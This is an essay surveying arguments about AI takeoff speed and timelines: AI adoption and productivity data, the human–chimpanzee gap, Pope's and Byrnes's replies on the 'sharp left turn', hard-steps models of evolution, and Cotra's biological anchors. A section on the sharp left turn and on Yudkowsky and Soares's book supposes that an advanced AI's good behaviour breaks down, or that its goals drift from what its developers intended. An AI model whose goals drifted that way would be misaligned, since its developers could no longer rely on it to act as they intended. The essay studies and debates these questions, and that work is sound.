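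They still disagree about whether researchers can build such a system before AI has spread through the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor think that it would have to learn from long experience in the real world, which would slow its development to the pace of adoption. *AI 2027* expects AI companies to build it largely by automating their own research. When the statement appeared, the *AI 2027* team's median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to remain better than AI at many jobs for at least fifty years. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes the crux as whether AI will progress more like AlphaZero, which could improve entirely on a computer, or more like self-driving cars, which engineers had to test in painstaking field trials.

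The dispute is hard to settle with adoption data because both sides expect AI to spread slowly over the next few years. A surge in productivity before anyone has built strong AGI would be more informative. It would show that even limited AI can avoid the delays that held back electricity.

### Widespread use and measured effects

Surveys that count users can overstate how far adoption has advanced. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, which produces text, images or code. But most used it only occasionally, and Narayanan and Kapoor report that it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The same study estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies that an hour of work with AI was about 25% more productive than an hour without it. At that rate, people would have to use AI for 40% of their working hours to raise productivity by 10%.

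The comparison with earlier technologies also depends on what counts as use. Generative AI reached 40% of American adults within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers reached 20% in three years. But a computer was expensive, and its owner might use it for hours a day, while anyone can try a chatbot for free. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI might turn out to have spread more slowly than the personal computer if surveys measured hours of use instead of the number of users.

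The AI Futures Project answers that time spent using a technology is a poor measure of its importance, since people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon and it has still changed retailing. An official could also use AI once to set a policy that affects millions. This is a reasonable objection to counting hours, but it also applies to counting users. Forecasters need evidence of what changed because people used the technology.

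Software development is a particularly useful test because AI is already very good at writing code, programmers have taken it up exceptionally fast, and few regulations stand in the way. Dubach's *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* reviews the evidence as of October 2026. In a trial in early 2025, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools when working on code they knew well, yet believed the tools had made them faster. The result applies only to those developers and to tools that are long out of date, but it shows why a survey asking people whether AI helps them can mislead. METR's later estimates were not reliable enough to establish how large the gains had become. DORA, a research programme on how companies develop software, linked AI use to both faster delivery of new software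 and more instability.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, explain the modest effect by describing the job as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Someone has to decide what to build, write the code, and make sure it works for the people who need it. AI has so far mainly affected the writing of code.

If writing code takes half of a developer's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the same amount of software takes 55% as long to produce, so output rises by about 80%. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, output could only double. To produce ten times as much, the developer would need AI to take over nine-tenths of the whole job.

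The case therefore supports only part of the historical argument. Adoption was fast, which suggests that the slow spread of electric motors is a poor guide to how quickly people will start using AI. But the tools' effect on output has been much harder to find than their use, as David would have expected. Narayanan and Kapoor think that deciding and delivering will be hard to automate however capable AI becomes, because they depend on more than technical skill. The AI Futures Project expects sufficiently capable systems to do those parts as well, whereas electric motors only replaced the engine and people had to work out how to redesign the factory.

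## What does the gap between humans and chimpanzees show?

Steam, electricity and computers changed what people could do, but people still did the inventing. The evolution of human intelligence is a different kind of precedent because it changed the ability to invent. Yudkowsky has argued from it since 2008, when he and Hanson debated AI takeoff on the blog they then shared. In *Hard Takeoff*, an essay from that debate, he took the gap between humans and chimpanzees as a slight hint that general intelligence has a threshold, just as a machine can work far better once the last gear is in place.

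1. The lineages leading to humans and chimpanzees split six or seven million years ago, which is recent by the standards of evolution.
2. The biological differences are small. The human brain is about three times as large and has few new structures.
3. The difference in power is vast. Humans have been to the Moon, and chimpanzees survive largely where humans let them.
4. Modest changes to a mind can therefore bring enormous returns, at least over part of the range.
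5. AI developers may reach the same part of the range, and their systems may then improve just as abruptly.

Critics dispute both the biology and the step from biology to AI.

### How different the two brains are

Six or seven million years is only about 1% of the time since animals first had brains, but it is still roughly 300,000 generations of natural selection.

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by dissolving brain tissue and counting the cell nuclei in samples of the liquid. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), she reports that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons. About 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer that is central to language and planning, compared with an estimated six or seven billion or so in the chimpanzee cortex. She concludes that the human brain has about as many neurons as we should expect in a primate brain of its size.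 This supports the claim that the biological difference is small, although a neuron count doesn't measure how the neurons are connected.

Yudkowsky thinks the connections matter more. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he attributes most of the difference between modern humans and *Australopithecus*, an upright ape with a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's, to better "software". Part of his argument is based on how much energy brains use. An adult human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, so natural selection should enlarge it only while the benefit of extra tissue outweighs the energy it needs. Our ancestors' brains kept growing for about two million years. Yudkowsky infers that extra tissue was becoming more valuable, presumably because better wiring made better use of it.

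Human brains might instead have grown because the energy they need became easier to get. Herculano-Houzel has argued that cooking made a large brain possible, because people get more energy from cooked food in less time. If she is right, brains could have grown without any increase in the returns to intelligence.

Other versions of the argument emphasize brain size. If a threefold larger brain explains most of the gap, adding hardware to an AI system might also bring disproportionately large gains. AI Impacts replies that if hardware were such a cheap way to improve a system, developers would already be using a lot of it as they approached human level. Adding hardware would cause a jump only if it suddenly became this effective, perhaps because someone had just found a much better algorithm.

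A related argument is that human brains are nearly identical compared with those of other animals, so an AI system that had climbed from the level of a mouse to that of a dull human should need only a short step to reach genius. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) contrasts this idea with data Katja Grace had collected, in which computers took decades to cross the human range in several fields. One explanation for such a wide range is that people carry different harmful mutations, much as cars of the same model would vary widely in speed if each had different broken parts. Grace's cases show that similar brains can perform very differently and that engineers can take a long time to close the gap, but the cases were narrow skills such as board games, so they don't settle how fast a general system would improve.

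### Culture and individual intelligence

The difference in power between humans and chimpanzees is vast today, but most of it is recent. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, yet nearly all its population growth has come since 10,000 BC. There are now billions of people, while wild chimpanzees number a few hundred thousand at most. Human brains have changed little in those twelve thousand years, but the stock of tools, crops, techniques and institutions that each generation inherited has grown.

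Esther Herrmann and colleagues looked for the mental difference behind this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007). They gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. The physical tests involved finding hidden rewards, comparing quantities and choosing tools. The social tests involved copying a solution, following a gaze and working out what someone was trying to do.

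| Group | Physical tests | Social tests |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

In one social test, an experimenter demonstrated how to pop open a plastic tube with a reward inside. The children tended to copy the method, while the apes tended to smash or bite the tube. At this age, children seem no better than chimpanzees at understanding the physical world, but far better at learning from others. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the apes, because they had to learn from a member of another species. It also can't show how much individual reasoning adds later, since the children's brains still had years to develop.

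The anthropologist Joseph Henrich goes further in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), arguing that humans owe their dominance mainly to culture that accumulates over many generations, and that individuals without it are not especially capable. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, which ran out of food in 1861 in a part of the Australian interior where Aboriginal people were living well. The explorers ate nardoo, a local fern, but did not know how to prepare it safely, and they grew weaker however much they ate. They had ordinary human brains but lacked the knowledge that Aboriginal people had built up over many lifetimes.

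If Henrich is right, the gap is poor evidence that a small improvement in an individual mind brings vast power. AI Impacts similarly argues that humans may owe their success to group intelligence made possible by innovations such as language. Yudkowsky addressed this problem in a section of his 2013 report, which considers how much of the gap to credit to smarter individuals and how much to a one-time gain in the transition to humans.

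The cultural explanation doesn't rule out a threshold, though. Suppose each generation of a group keeps 95% of what its parents knew and adds new knowledge equal to 4% of that stock. The group's knowledge then shrinks by 1% a generation. If the group gets slightly better at copying and keeps 97%, its knowledge grows by 1% a generation instead. After a thousand generations, the poorer copiers have almost nothing left, while the better copiers have about 21,000 times as much as they started with, even though they need not be much cleverer.

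The threshold in this model is sharp, but growth just above it is slow, with knowledge doubling about every 70 generations. An AI system could likewise cross a threshold without any sudden visible effect. How fast growth followed would depend on how far the system got past the threshold and how long each round of learning took.

### What natural selection was selecting for

Christiano gave the best-known reply to the argument in his 2018 essay on takeoff. Richard Ngo quotes the reply at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) and calls it the "changing selection pressures" argument.

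Christiano points out that natural selection among chimpanzees doesn't mainly reward making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. So there may be simple changes that would make chimpanzees much better at these things but never spread because they brought little benefit at the time. When circumstances change, a skill that hardly affected survival can become valuable, and selection for it can begin quite suddenly. Selection also acts mainly on individuals, while much of the benefit of human intelligence goes to groups. For example, someone who teaches a useful technique to the next generation may gain almost nothing from it.

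AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems from the beginning. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to improve fairly steadily, even if features that nobody is working on change abruptly. Performance also improved fairly steadily in AI Impacts' study of past inventions.

AI Impacts also reasons that if selection had favoured human-like success all along, creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains could have been like humans but somewhat less capable. If so, the gap we see exists because evolution did not select for such creatures, and careful developers could fill it with a series of intermediate systems.

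*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* objects that this doesn't explain away the speed of the change. If intelligence is pictured as height on a landscape, evolution crosses that landscape in small steps, so a quick rise in intelligence means the ground is steep in at least one place. Developers who deliberately seek greater intelligence are, if anything, more likely to reach the steep ground than a process that moves for other reasons.

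A reader replied that, on Christiano's account, evolution hardly selected for intelligence before our ancestors. Once it did, progress was fast by evolutionary standards but may well have been continuous. The reader concluded that evolution provides little evidence about whether AI will arrive suddenly or gradually.

The objection establishes that relatively small biological changes can produce a large gain in ability, but not that the gain comes in a single step. Each of the roughly 300,000 generations since the human and chimpanzee lineages split made only a small change. To know whether AI developers would make a similar gain in one step or a thousand, we need to know how many evolutionary steps one advance in AI research equals, and nobody has a good way to work that out.

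### Could developers overlook something simple?

Ngo splits Christiano's reply into two claims and gives each a very rough probability. The first, at 50%, is that simple changes would make chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture. The second, at 30%, is that people will continually pursue every simple and powerful change to their AI systems. If the claims are independent, the chance that both are true is 15%. But Christiano could be wrong about evolution and still be right about AI, so 15% is not an estimate of how likely a gradual takeoff is.

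On the first claim, Ngo notes that no other animal seems to have even a primitive language. Parrots lack one although they can form words well. He considers three explanations.

| Why other animals lack advanced culture | Ngo's probability that this is the main reason |
|---|---|
| It isn't very useful without better general and social skills | 40% |
| It would be useful, but selection doesn't directly favour it | 45% |
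| It is too complex to acquire without those other skills | 15% |

Only the second explanation fits Christiano's argument well. Language needs a listener as well as a speaker, and speakers may lie, so an individual might gain little from being the first to talk. But chimpanzees help each other in other ways, and altruism can begin among relatives and then spread. Ngo finds it hard to see why an early form of culture could not have begun the same way if it was so useful.

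The other two explanations leave more room for a sudden takeoff. Research by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland suggests that culture becomes much more useful as copying becomes more accurate. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the first error comes on average at the tenth learner, and at 95% it comes at the twentieth. A modest improvement in memory or social understanding could therefore make culture much more valuable, and the same might happen when an AI system acquires some prerequisite skill.

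The second claim matters more for forecasting. Researchers can neglect a good idea for years because nobody thinks of it or because respected people dismiss it. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book on the limits of simple neural networks, AI researchers largely dismissed the approach that now dominates the field. Ngo doubts that anyone who had never seen culture would have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from it.

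An obvious objection is that people overlook ideas in every field, yet AI Impacts found that large jumps are rare. Ngo replies that AI differs from most technologies because people design only its broad outline. An automatic training process does the detailed work, and engineers understand the result poorly, so an overlooked idea may be harder to notice. It may also have a larger effect when someone finds it, because more computing power will be available by then. That larger effect depends on the idea making all the available hardware more effective. If the idea is mainly a substitute for more computing power, steady growth in hardware makes progress smoother instead.

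Developers may also be unable to select for what they want. They train systems on tasks that are easy to measure and hope the skills carry over to other tasks, as they did with GPT-3. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* objects that AI researchers have mostly improved narrow substitutes for intelligence. If usefulness depends on abilities nobody measures, the difference between evolution and AI development is smaller than Christiano suggests.

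Ngo mentions two considerations that weaken his own objection. Developers already know about humans, so they can look for culture, language and other abilities that evolution produced only by chance. People can also make up for what an AI system lacks, as AI Impacts pointed out, whereas an animal has to find food, avoid predators and raise its young by itself. This help from people is a strong reason to expect AI to become useful gradually, but a weaker reason to expect gradual change when AI stops needing it. After working through the argument, Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

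### The sharp left turn

In 2022 Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restated the argument in terms of modern AI and called the event he feared a "sharp left turn". He guesses that a team will build a system that generalises far beyond its training and masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. The system may not need training in each field, just as humans could build rockets without their ancestors being selected for rocket engineering. Soares also expects the system's good behaviour to break down at the same time, because whatever produced that behaviour worked only in familiar conditions.

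Pope (2023) replies in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the human jump had a cause that AI development lacks. Most animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly all of that learning disappears when they die. Only genes carry much information to the next generation, and genes change slowly. Human culture removed this limit by letting people pass on part of what they had learned.

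Pope roughly estimates the size of the effect by assuming that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives in culture, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. These figures are guesses, and a brain update may not be comparable to a genetic one, but even a rate a thousand times lower would explain a very large jump. On this account, individual brains could improve smoothly while their effect on the world changed abruptly.

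Pope sees no comparable waste in AI training. Developers put most of their computing power into one large training run, rather than running billions of steps of learning, deleting the result and then making one small change to the design. They train each new model from scratch, but each leading model uses several times as much computing power as the last. If the factor is ten, all the earlier models together used only about 11% as much as the newest one, so reusing their training would gain little.

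Researchers have tried systems in which an outer loop adjusts an inner learner. Pope cites one well-known method that used 10 to 40 times as much computing power in its inner loop as in its outer loop. For evolution, that ratio was in the billions. Pope also cites a later study that got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the method's inner loop.

Critics have questioned Pope's account of biology because many animals pass on more than genes. Beavers inherit dams, for example, and many young animals learn from their parents. If such channels are common, it is surprising that such a large gain went unused. Pope answers that these channels carry a roughly fixed amount, so each generation gets the same head start as the one before. Human culture is different because the amount it carries can keep growing.

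Human history as a whole is harder to explain with a single bottleneck. People had culture for tens of thousands of years before farming, and growth accelerated greatly with farming and again with industry. Removing the bottleneck may have been necessary for these later changes, but it didn't determine when they came. This weakens the claim that we understand the mechanism behind humanity's rise well enough to rule it out for AI.

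Pope doesn't rule out a fast takeoff. AI systems might speed up AI research, or collect and analyse new data for themselves much faster than human scientists can. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture, and thinks forecasters should study it directly by experimenting on current systems. In a later reply to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, Pope said he also objects to using evolution as a guide to aspects of AI other than the sharp left turn.

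Yudkowsky and Soares used evolution again in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), though mainly to argue about what AI systems will want. Natural selection favoured ancestors who liked energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sweeteners with the taste but not the energy. The book argues that AI could drift from its developers' aims in the same way. Pope had already criticised such comparisons. He argues that a modern person is a new learner who grew up with sweeteners, not an ancient human moved into a new environment. On his view, the example shows that two separately trained systems can behave differently, which is little evidence of how one trained system will behave somewhere new. Even if the book is right about AI's goals, the sweetener example gives no reason to expect a sudden gain in ability.

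### Which part of AI development resembles evolution?

Much of this disagreement comes from matching evolution to different things. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes distinguishes an outer algorithm, which searches for something that works, from the inner algorithm it finds. In biology, evolution is the outer algorithm, and the brain's way of learning and acting is the inner one. The comparison also needs a third level, the effects on the world, because a small change in a brain can have a large effect once many people share what they know.

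| Whose view | What plays the part of evolution | What plays the part of a learning brain | What plays the part of civilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | The training process | The trained model | The model mastering fields it was never trained in |
| Christiano | Developers choosing what to improve | The AI systems they build | A fairly steady rise in usefulness |
| Pope | A search over designs and settings, which uses little computing power | A training run | Nothing on the same scale, though AI research by AI is a partial match |
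| Byrnes | Programmers writing a learning algorithm | A training run, which may continue indefinitely | AI systems working things out without help |

Byrnes prefers to compare the genome to a program's code. The genome specifies how a brain learns, and the brain then learns over a lifetime, much as programmers write a learning algorithm and then run it. He expects programmers to design the algorithm deliberately rather than evolve it over thousands of generations. Engineers designed aircraft this way, though the Wright brothers did borrow ideas from soaring birds.

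He also has a more technical reason. Automated search works best for programs that are very complicated but quick to run, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs, because a computer can test them millions of times. It suits learning algorithms less well, because they rest on fairly simple principles and a single run can occupy a supercomputer for weeks.

Large language models partly fit both accounts. People wrote the training algorithm, as Byrnes expects, but automatic training produced abilities that nobody designed, including a limited ability to learn from examples in a prompt. Byrnes doesn't think this kind of learning would be enough for AGI by itself. If it became much more powerful, training would resemble evolution more closely than Byrnes allows, as the analogy Yudkowsky and Soares draw suggests.

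### Learning without outside help

Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, rejects the usual comparison with evolution but still thinks something like a sharp left turn is likely. He argues that Pope explains only part of what made culture powerful. People pass on ideas, but they also reject bad ones and build on those that remain. Together, these three abilities let a group keep learning indefinitely.

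He imagines a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody has given them new data. AlphaZero could improve at chess in a similar way because the rules determine who has won each game. A computer program can likewise check a formal mathematical proof. But no such program can check a business plan or a theory in economics, which people judge by their sense of whether it fits with everything else they know.

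For Byrnes, the sharp left turn is the point at which AI systems can do this in any field without human help. In January 2025, he thought publicly available models could not do it to any significant degree. They could notice a mistake while answering a question, but they didn't permanently correct what they knew and build on the correction. He added that unreleased systems might already be starting to do so.

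A reader of the review replied that progress should be gradual because computing power is so expensive. The reader cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the computing power needed for training rises as the 20th power of the accuracy wanted, so doubling the accuracy takes about a million times as much. Byrnes answered that he had in mind a different kind of improvement, like that of humans, who went from stone tools to nuclear weapons over 100,000 years with much the same brains. AI models, by contrast, had so far improved mainly because people gave them more computing power, more data or better training methods.

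Byrnes's argument gives better reason to think that open-ended learning would matter than that it would arrive suddenly. Early humans could already learn from one another, and the effects took tens of thousands of years to become overwhelming. AI systems could go through the cycle much faster, but they might also do it badly at first and need people to reject their mistakes. He expects the transition to be more gradual than a single training run and suggests it might take a couple of years. That would be a very short time for governments and employers, but long enough for developers to see it happening.

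### Evidence that would favour either side

The most direct test would be based on Byrnes's example of the mathematicians. Researchers could leave a group of AI systems to work for a month in a field where no program can check the answers, without new data, a larger model or a better training method, and then measure how much the systems' knowledge and ability had improved. If earlier systems gained nothing and a new one kept improving across many fields, that would be strong evidence for the threshold Yudkowsky and Soares describe. The results would favour Christiano's view if each of several generations learned a little more than the last and was already useful with human help.

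Ngo's objection needs a different test, one that checks whether developers are overlooking simple and powerful changes. Researchers could try each new idea on small and large models, holding computing power fixed within each comparison. If ideas consistently improve larger models more, a late discovery could cause a bigger jump than the same discovery would have caused years earlier. Similar gains at every scale would make his concern less serious.

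Comparisons between AI models of different sizes are also relevant to AI Impacts' imagined creature with a chimpanzee-sized brain. If Christiano is right, a small model trained for usefulness should do most of what a larger one does, only less well. Pope quotes OpenAI's report that it could predict some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. This is evidence of smooth improvement, but only in the aspects OpenAI could predict. The closest AI equivalent of the human–chimpanzee gap would be a broadly useful ability that was missing from one model but fully developed in another trained the same way with about three times the computing power.

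## Do other events in evolution tell us how hard or how sudden AI will be?

The argument from chimpanzees concerns only the last six or seven million of evolution's roughly four billion years. Forecasters have used the rest of that history too. Some take it as evidence that human-level AI is feasible, others use it to estimate how much computing power AI will need, and a few use it to judge how quickly major changes happen.

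### Evolution as proof of feasibility

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers argued that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, so people can probably produce it too, and before long. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar point in the 1970s by comparing AI to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that something heavier than air could fly long before anyone built an aeroplane.

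Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two versions of the argument from evolution. The first is that intelligence can't be extremely hard to design if a blind process found it. The second is that engineers could rerun evolution on a fast enough computer. They estimate that the world's animals have about 10^25 neurons in total. A computer would need to perform between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second to simulate a billion years of that activity in one year, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons were. (Their own inputs put the lower end nearer 10^34.) The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10^16, and a century of progress at the usual pace would have multiplied that by only about 10^15. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's wasted effort, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, but Shulman and Bostrom could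 not say whether this would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10^5 or 10^25.

Both versions assume that the evolution of intelligence was not a fluke. Shulman and Bostrom point out that our own existence is poor evidence for this. If intelligence evolved on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, the inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence evolved almost everywhere. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

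Philosophers disagree about how to correct for it. Suppose a fair coin decides whether to create ten people or a thousand, each in a numbered room, and you find yourself in room 7. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the people who exist, so you should be about 99% sure that there are only ten, since a low room number would be unusual among a thousand. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence favours theories on which more people like you exist. This makes the larger group a hundred times more likely before you see your room number, and seeing that you are in room 7 brings the odds back to even.

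The argument about AI depends heavily on which assumption we choose. The self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because many more planets would then have observers like us. Someone who began by thinking the two scenarios equally likely would end up thinking easy evolution about 10^1000 times as likely. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that readers may object to settling a biological question with almost no biological evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, our existence is not evidence either way, so we need evidence that the selection effect could not have produced.

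### Crows and octopuses

Intelligent observers will always find that intelligence evolved among their own ancestors, however unlikely that was. Cases of convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at the same ability, are better evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve, because nothing guarantees that observers will find them. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without any training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

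These cases make it unlikely that a nearly impossible barrier lies between the first nervous systems and a crow's brain. They are much weaker evidence about what came before and after. Crows, octopuses and humans all inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor, so the origin of neurons could still have been a fluke. No other surviving lineage has human-level abilities, so we have no second example to suggest that the last stretch was easy, though humans might have prevented one from appearing by occupying its niche. In slides on the same argument, Shulman lists three possibilities: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily from such animals, the step from crow or chimpanzee to human is hard, or our shared wormlike ancestor happened to have a brain design that was unusually easy to extend.

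The third possibility has a parallel in AI. Chess programs surpassed people at chess but were not a useful starting point for general intelligence, and an octopus brain might be a similar dead end.

### Carter's hard steps

The timing of human evolution provides another clue. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans had appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of ten billion years. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, he would have expected humans to appear much earlier. He saw no reason for the usual time to be close to the life of a star, so a match would be a strange coincidence. He concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, and that Earth is one of the rare planets where it evolved in time.

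Carter attributed the difficulty to one or two "hard steps", each of which would take longer on average than the planet stays habitable. Later writers developed the mathematics. On the few planets where all the steps succeed, they fall like points dropped at random on a line, because each was equally likely at any moment. If there are *n* hard steps and the planet is habitable for a time *T*, step *m* comes on average at

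*mT*/(*n* + 1)

On average, a single hard step would come halfway through the habitable period, and the last of four would come 80% of the way through. Scientists now expect the warming Sun to make Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years. That means humans appeared roughly 80% of the way through, which fits four hard steps best.

We can infer roughly how many hard steps there were from the timing, but almost nothing about how hard they were. Shulman and Bostrom quote an illustration by Hanson, in which people have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error and we hear only about those who succeed. Even if one lock would take a million years to pick on average, the people who succeeded would have opened it in about 15 minutes, roughly the same time as for a lock that usually takes ten hours.

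Shulman and Bostrom infer from the model that at most one hard step has occurred since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, so AI engineers probably don't have to repeat a long series of lucky accidents from that period. But one such step could have occurred, and the model sets no limit on how hard it was.

### Was Earth lucky or just slow?

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) proposes that there were no hard steps. Its main objection is to Carter's assumption that nothing would have delayed an easy process. Long-term human settlement needs at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level, which the atmosphere reached reliably only about 400 million years ago. So humans could not have lived on Earth during the first 91% of its history, however easily they might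 have evolved.

Mills and colleagues also question whether the supposed hard steps happened only once. Biologists widely treated the origin of chloroplasts, the parts of plant cells that capture sunlight, as a unique event until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had acquired similar structures independently about 100 million years ago. They know of only three such *Paulinella* species. If these had lived a billion years earlier and died out, they might have left no recognisable trace. In other cases, the first lineage to make an advance may have prevented others from making it by taking all the available space and food.

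These critics don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, and its defenders have adapted it. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, accepts that slow environmental changes delayed evolution. He adds about 1.5 billion years of these delays to the model, which lowers the best fit from four hard steps to two or three. His candidates for those steps are oxygen-producing photosynthesis, the complex cell and the emergence of humans. Hanson, in *Life Without Hard Steps?* on Overcoming Bias, still finds that about three to nine steps fit the record reasonably well, or fewer if delays took up part of the time.

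Astronomers may eventually help settle the dispute by looking for planets with oxygen-rich atmospheres made by life. Such atmospheres should be extremely rare if photosynthesis was a hard step, but common on Earth-like planets that are old enough if Mills and colleagues are right.

An answer from astronomy would not tell AI forecasters much, though, because engineers don't have to reinvent photosynthesis or the complex cell. Forecasters need to know about the last step, from an animal brain to a human one, and the two sides have little direct evidence about it. Watson counts it as hard because he sees no basic reason why a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years. Mills and colleagues reply that nearly every ingredient of human intelligence exists in other animals, and that Neanderthals may have been a second example of it until humans displaced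 them. The biological record gives some support to the view that human-level AI is feasible, but it doesn't show when it might arrive.

### Turning biology into a date

Ajeya Cotra tried to supply one in her 2020 report for Open Philanthropy on "biological anchors". In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she explained that she wanted to forecast AI that would speed up economic growth about tenfold. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, and then when someone could afford that much. The date depends on how fast computing gets cheaper, how fast developers increase their spending, and how fast better algorithms reduce the computation needed.

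The first and lowest estimate, called the lifetime anchor, draws on biology. If the brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 operations a second, a person who has lived for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, has used roughly 10^24 operations to learn what an adult knows.

The evolution anchor, the highest, assumes that a machine would have to repeat all the work of natural selection since the first neurons. Suppose about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, and their nervous systems performed about 10^4 operations a second on average, like a small worm's. Over a billion years (a little over 10^16 seconds), that comes to about 10^41 operations. Shulman and Bostrom's estimate for rerunning evolution, converted from a yearly rate to a total, is about 10^38 to 10^51, so the two calculations roughly agree.

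Cotra's other four anchors lie between these extremes. Three assume that a transformative system would need about as much computation to run as a brain, and use the behaviour of existing neural networks to estimate how much training it would need. They differ in how long the system must act before it gets feedback on its performance. Feedback is immediate for a system that predicts the next word, but may take months for one that runs a company. The longer the delay, the more computation each piece of feedback requires. The last anchor uses the size of the human genome to estimate how many adjustable numbers the system needs.

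Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them into one forecast, with a median date of about 2050. In 2022 she moved the median to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*, 2022). In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She changed her forecast because she had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, thought that training with quick feedback might be enough, and had seen AI improve surprisingly fast. New biological evidence had little to do with the change.

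### How the anchors have held up

Developers have already passed the lifetime anchor. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. That is about twenty human lifetimes of learning on Cotra's measure, yet GPT-4 did not transform the economy. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor little weight and expected machines to learn less efficiently than children, so this result doesn't contradict her prediction. But it shows that matching a brain's computation is not enough by itself to produce transformative AI. The evolution anchor is about five million billion times the computation used to train GPT-4.

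Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's other assumptions with what happened. She came close on the price of computing and on how much developers would spend, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. But she expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and the review puts the true figure at about 200%. Over five years, a given amount of computation becomes nearly four times as effective at the first rate and about 240 times as effective at the second. Cotra had said in the report that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

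This bears on Yudkowsky's criticism of the whole approach in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He objected that brains and machines use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs helps little in estimating how much the other needs. A brain runs on about 20 watts, he noted, but nobody would forecast that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He also expected the first human-level AI to use different methods from those of 2020, and thought better methods could change the computation required by a huge and unpredictable factor.

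One answer is that computation is more closely tied to ability than electricity is. Neural networks have improved fairly reliably as developers trained them with more computation, whereas giving the same machine more power only makes it hotter. The comparison with watts is therefore somewhat unfair. Even so, having more neurons doesn't guarantee that an animal is more capable. African elephants have about 250 billion neurons, nearly three times as many as people, but have not built a civilisation.

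Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy gave a more modest defence. He used the report mainly to set loose bounds on when AI might arrive, which doesn't require the brain and the machine to work alike. He argued that if the most wasteful method anyone can think of will become affordable this century, a better one will probably work sooner. This is a sensible use of the anchors, but the upper bound is less secure than it looks. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, if intelligence evolved on Earth only through extraordinary luck, one rerun of evolution would probably fail to produce it, and engineers might have to simulate a vast number of planets.

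The record since 2020 supports Cotra on the importance of computing power and Yudkowsky on algorithms, which turned out to be the weakest part of her forecast. Her model remains useful for showing how a date depends on each assumption. The biological anchors are the hardest part to test because they span a factor of 10^17, and almost any system built this century will fall within that range.

### What birds told the makers of aeroplanes

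Flight is a rare test of this kind of reasoning, because engineers did eventually match a biological original. Kokotajlo's 2021 post *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* uses it to answer people who think human-level AI must be far away because the brain is so complex, efficient and poorly understood. A sceptic in 1900 could have said the same about birds. The Wright brothers flew three years later without understanding feathers or muscles, in a machine that could not feed itself, repair itself or land on a branch.

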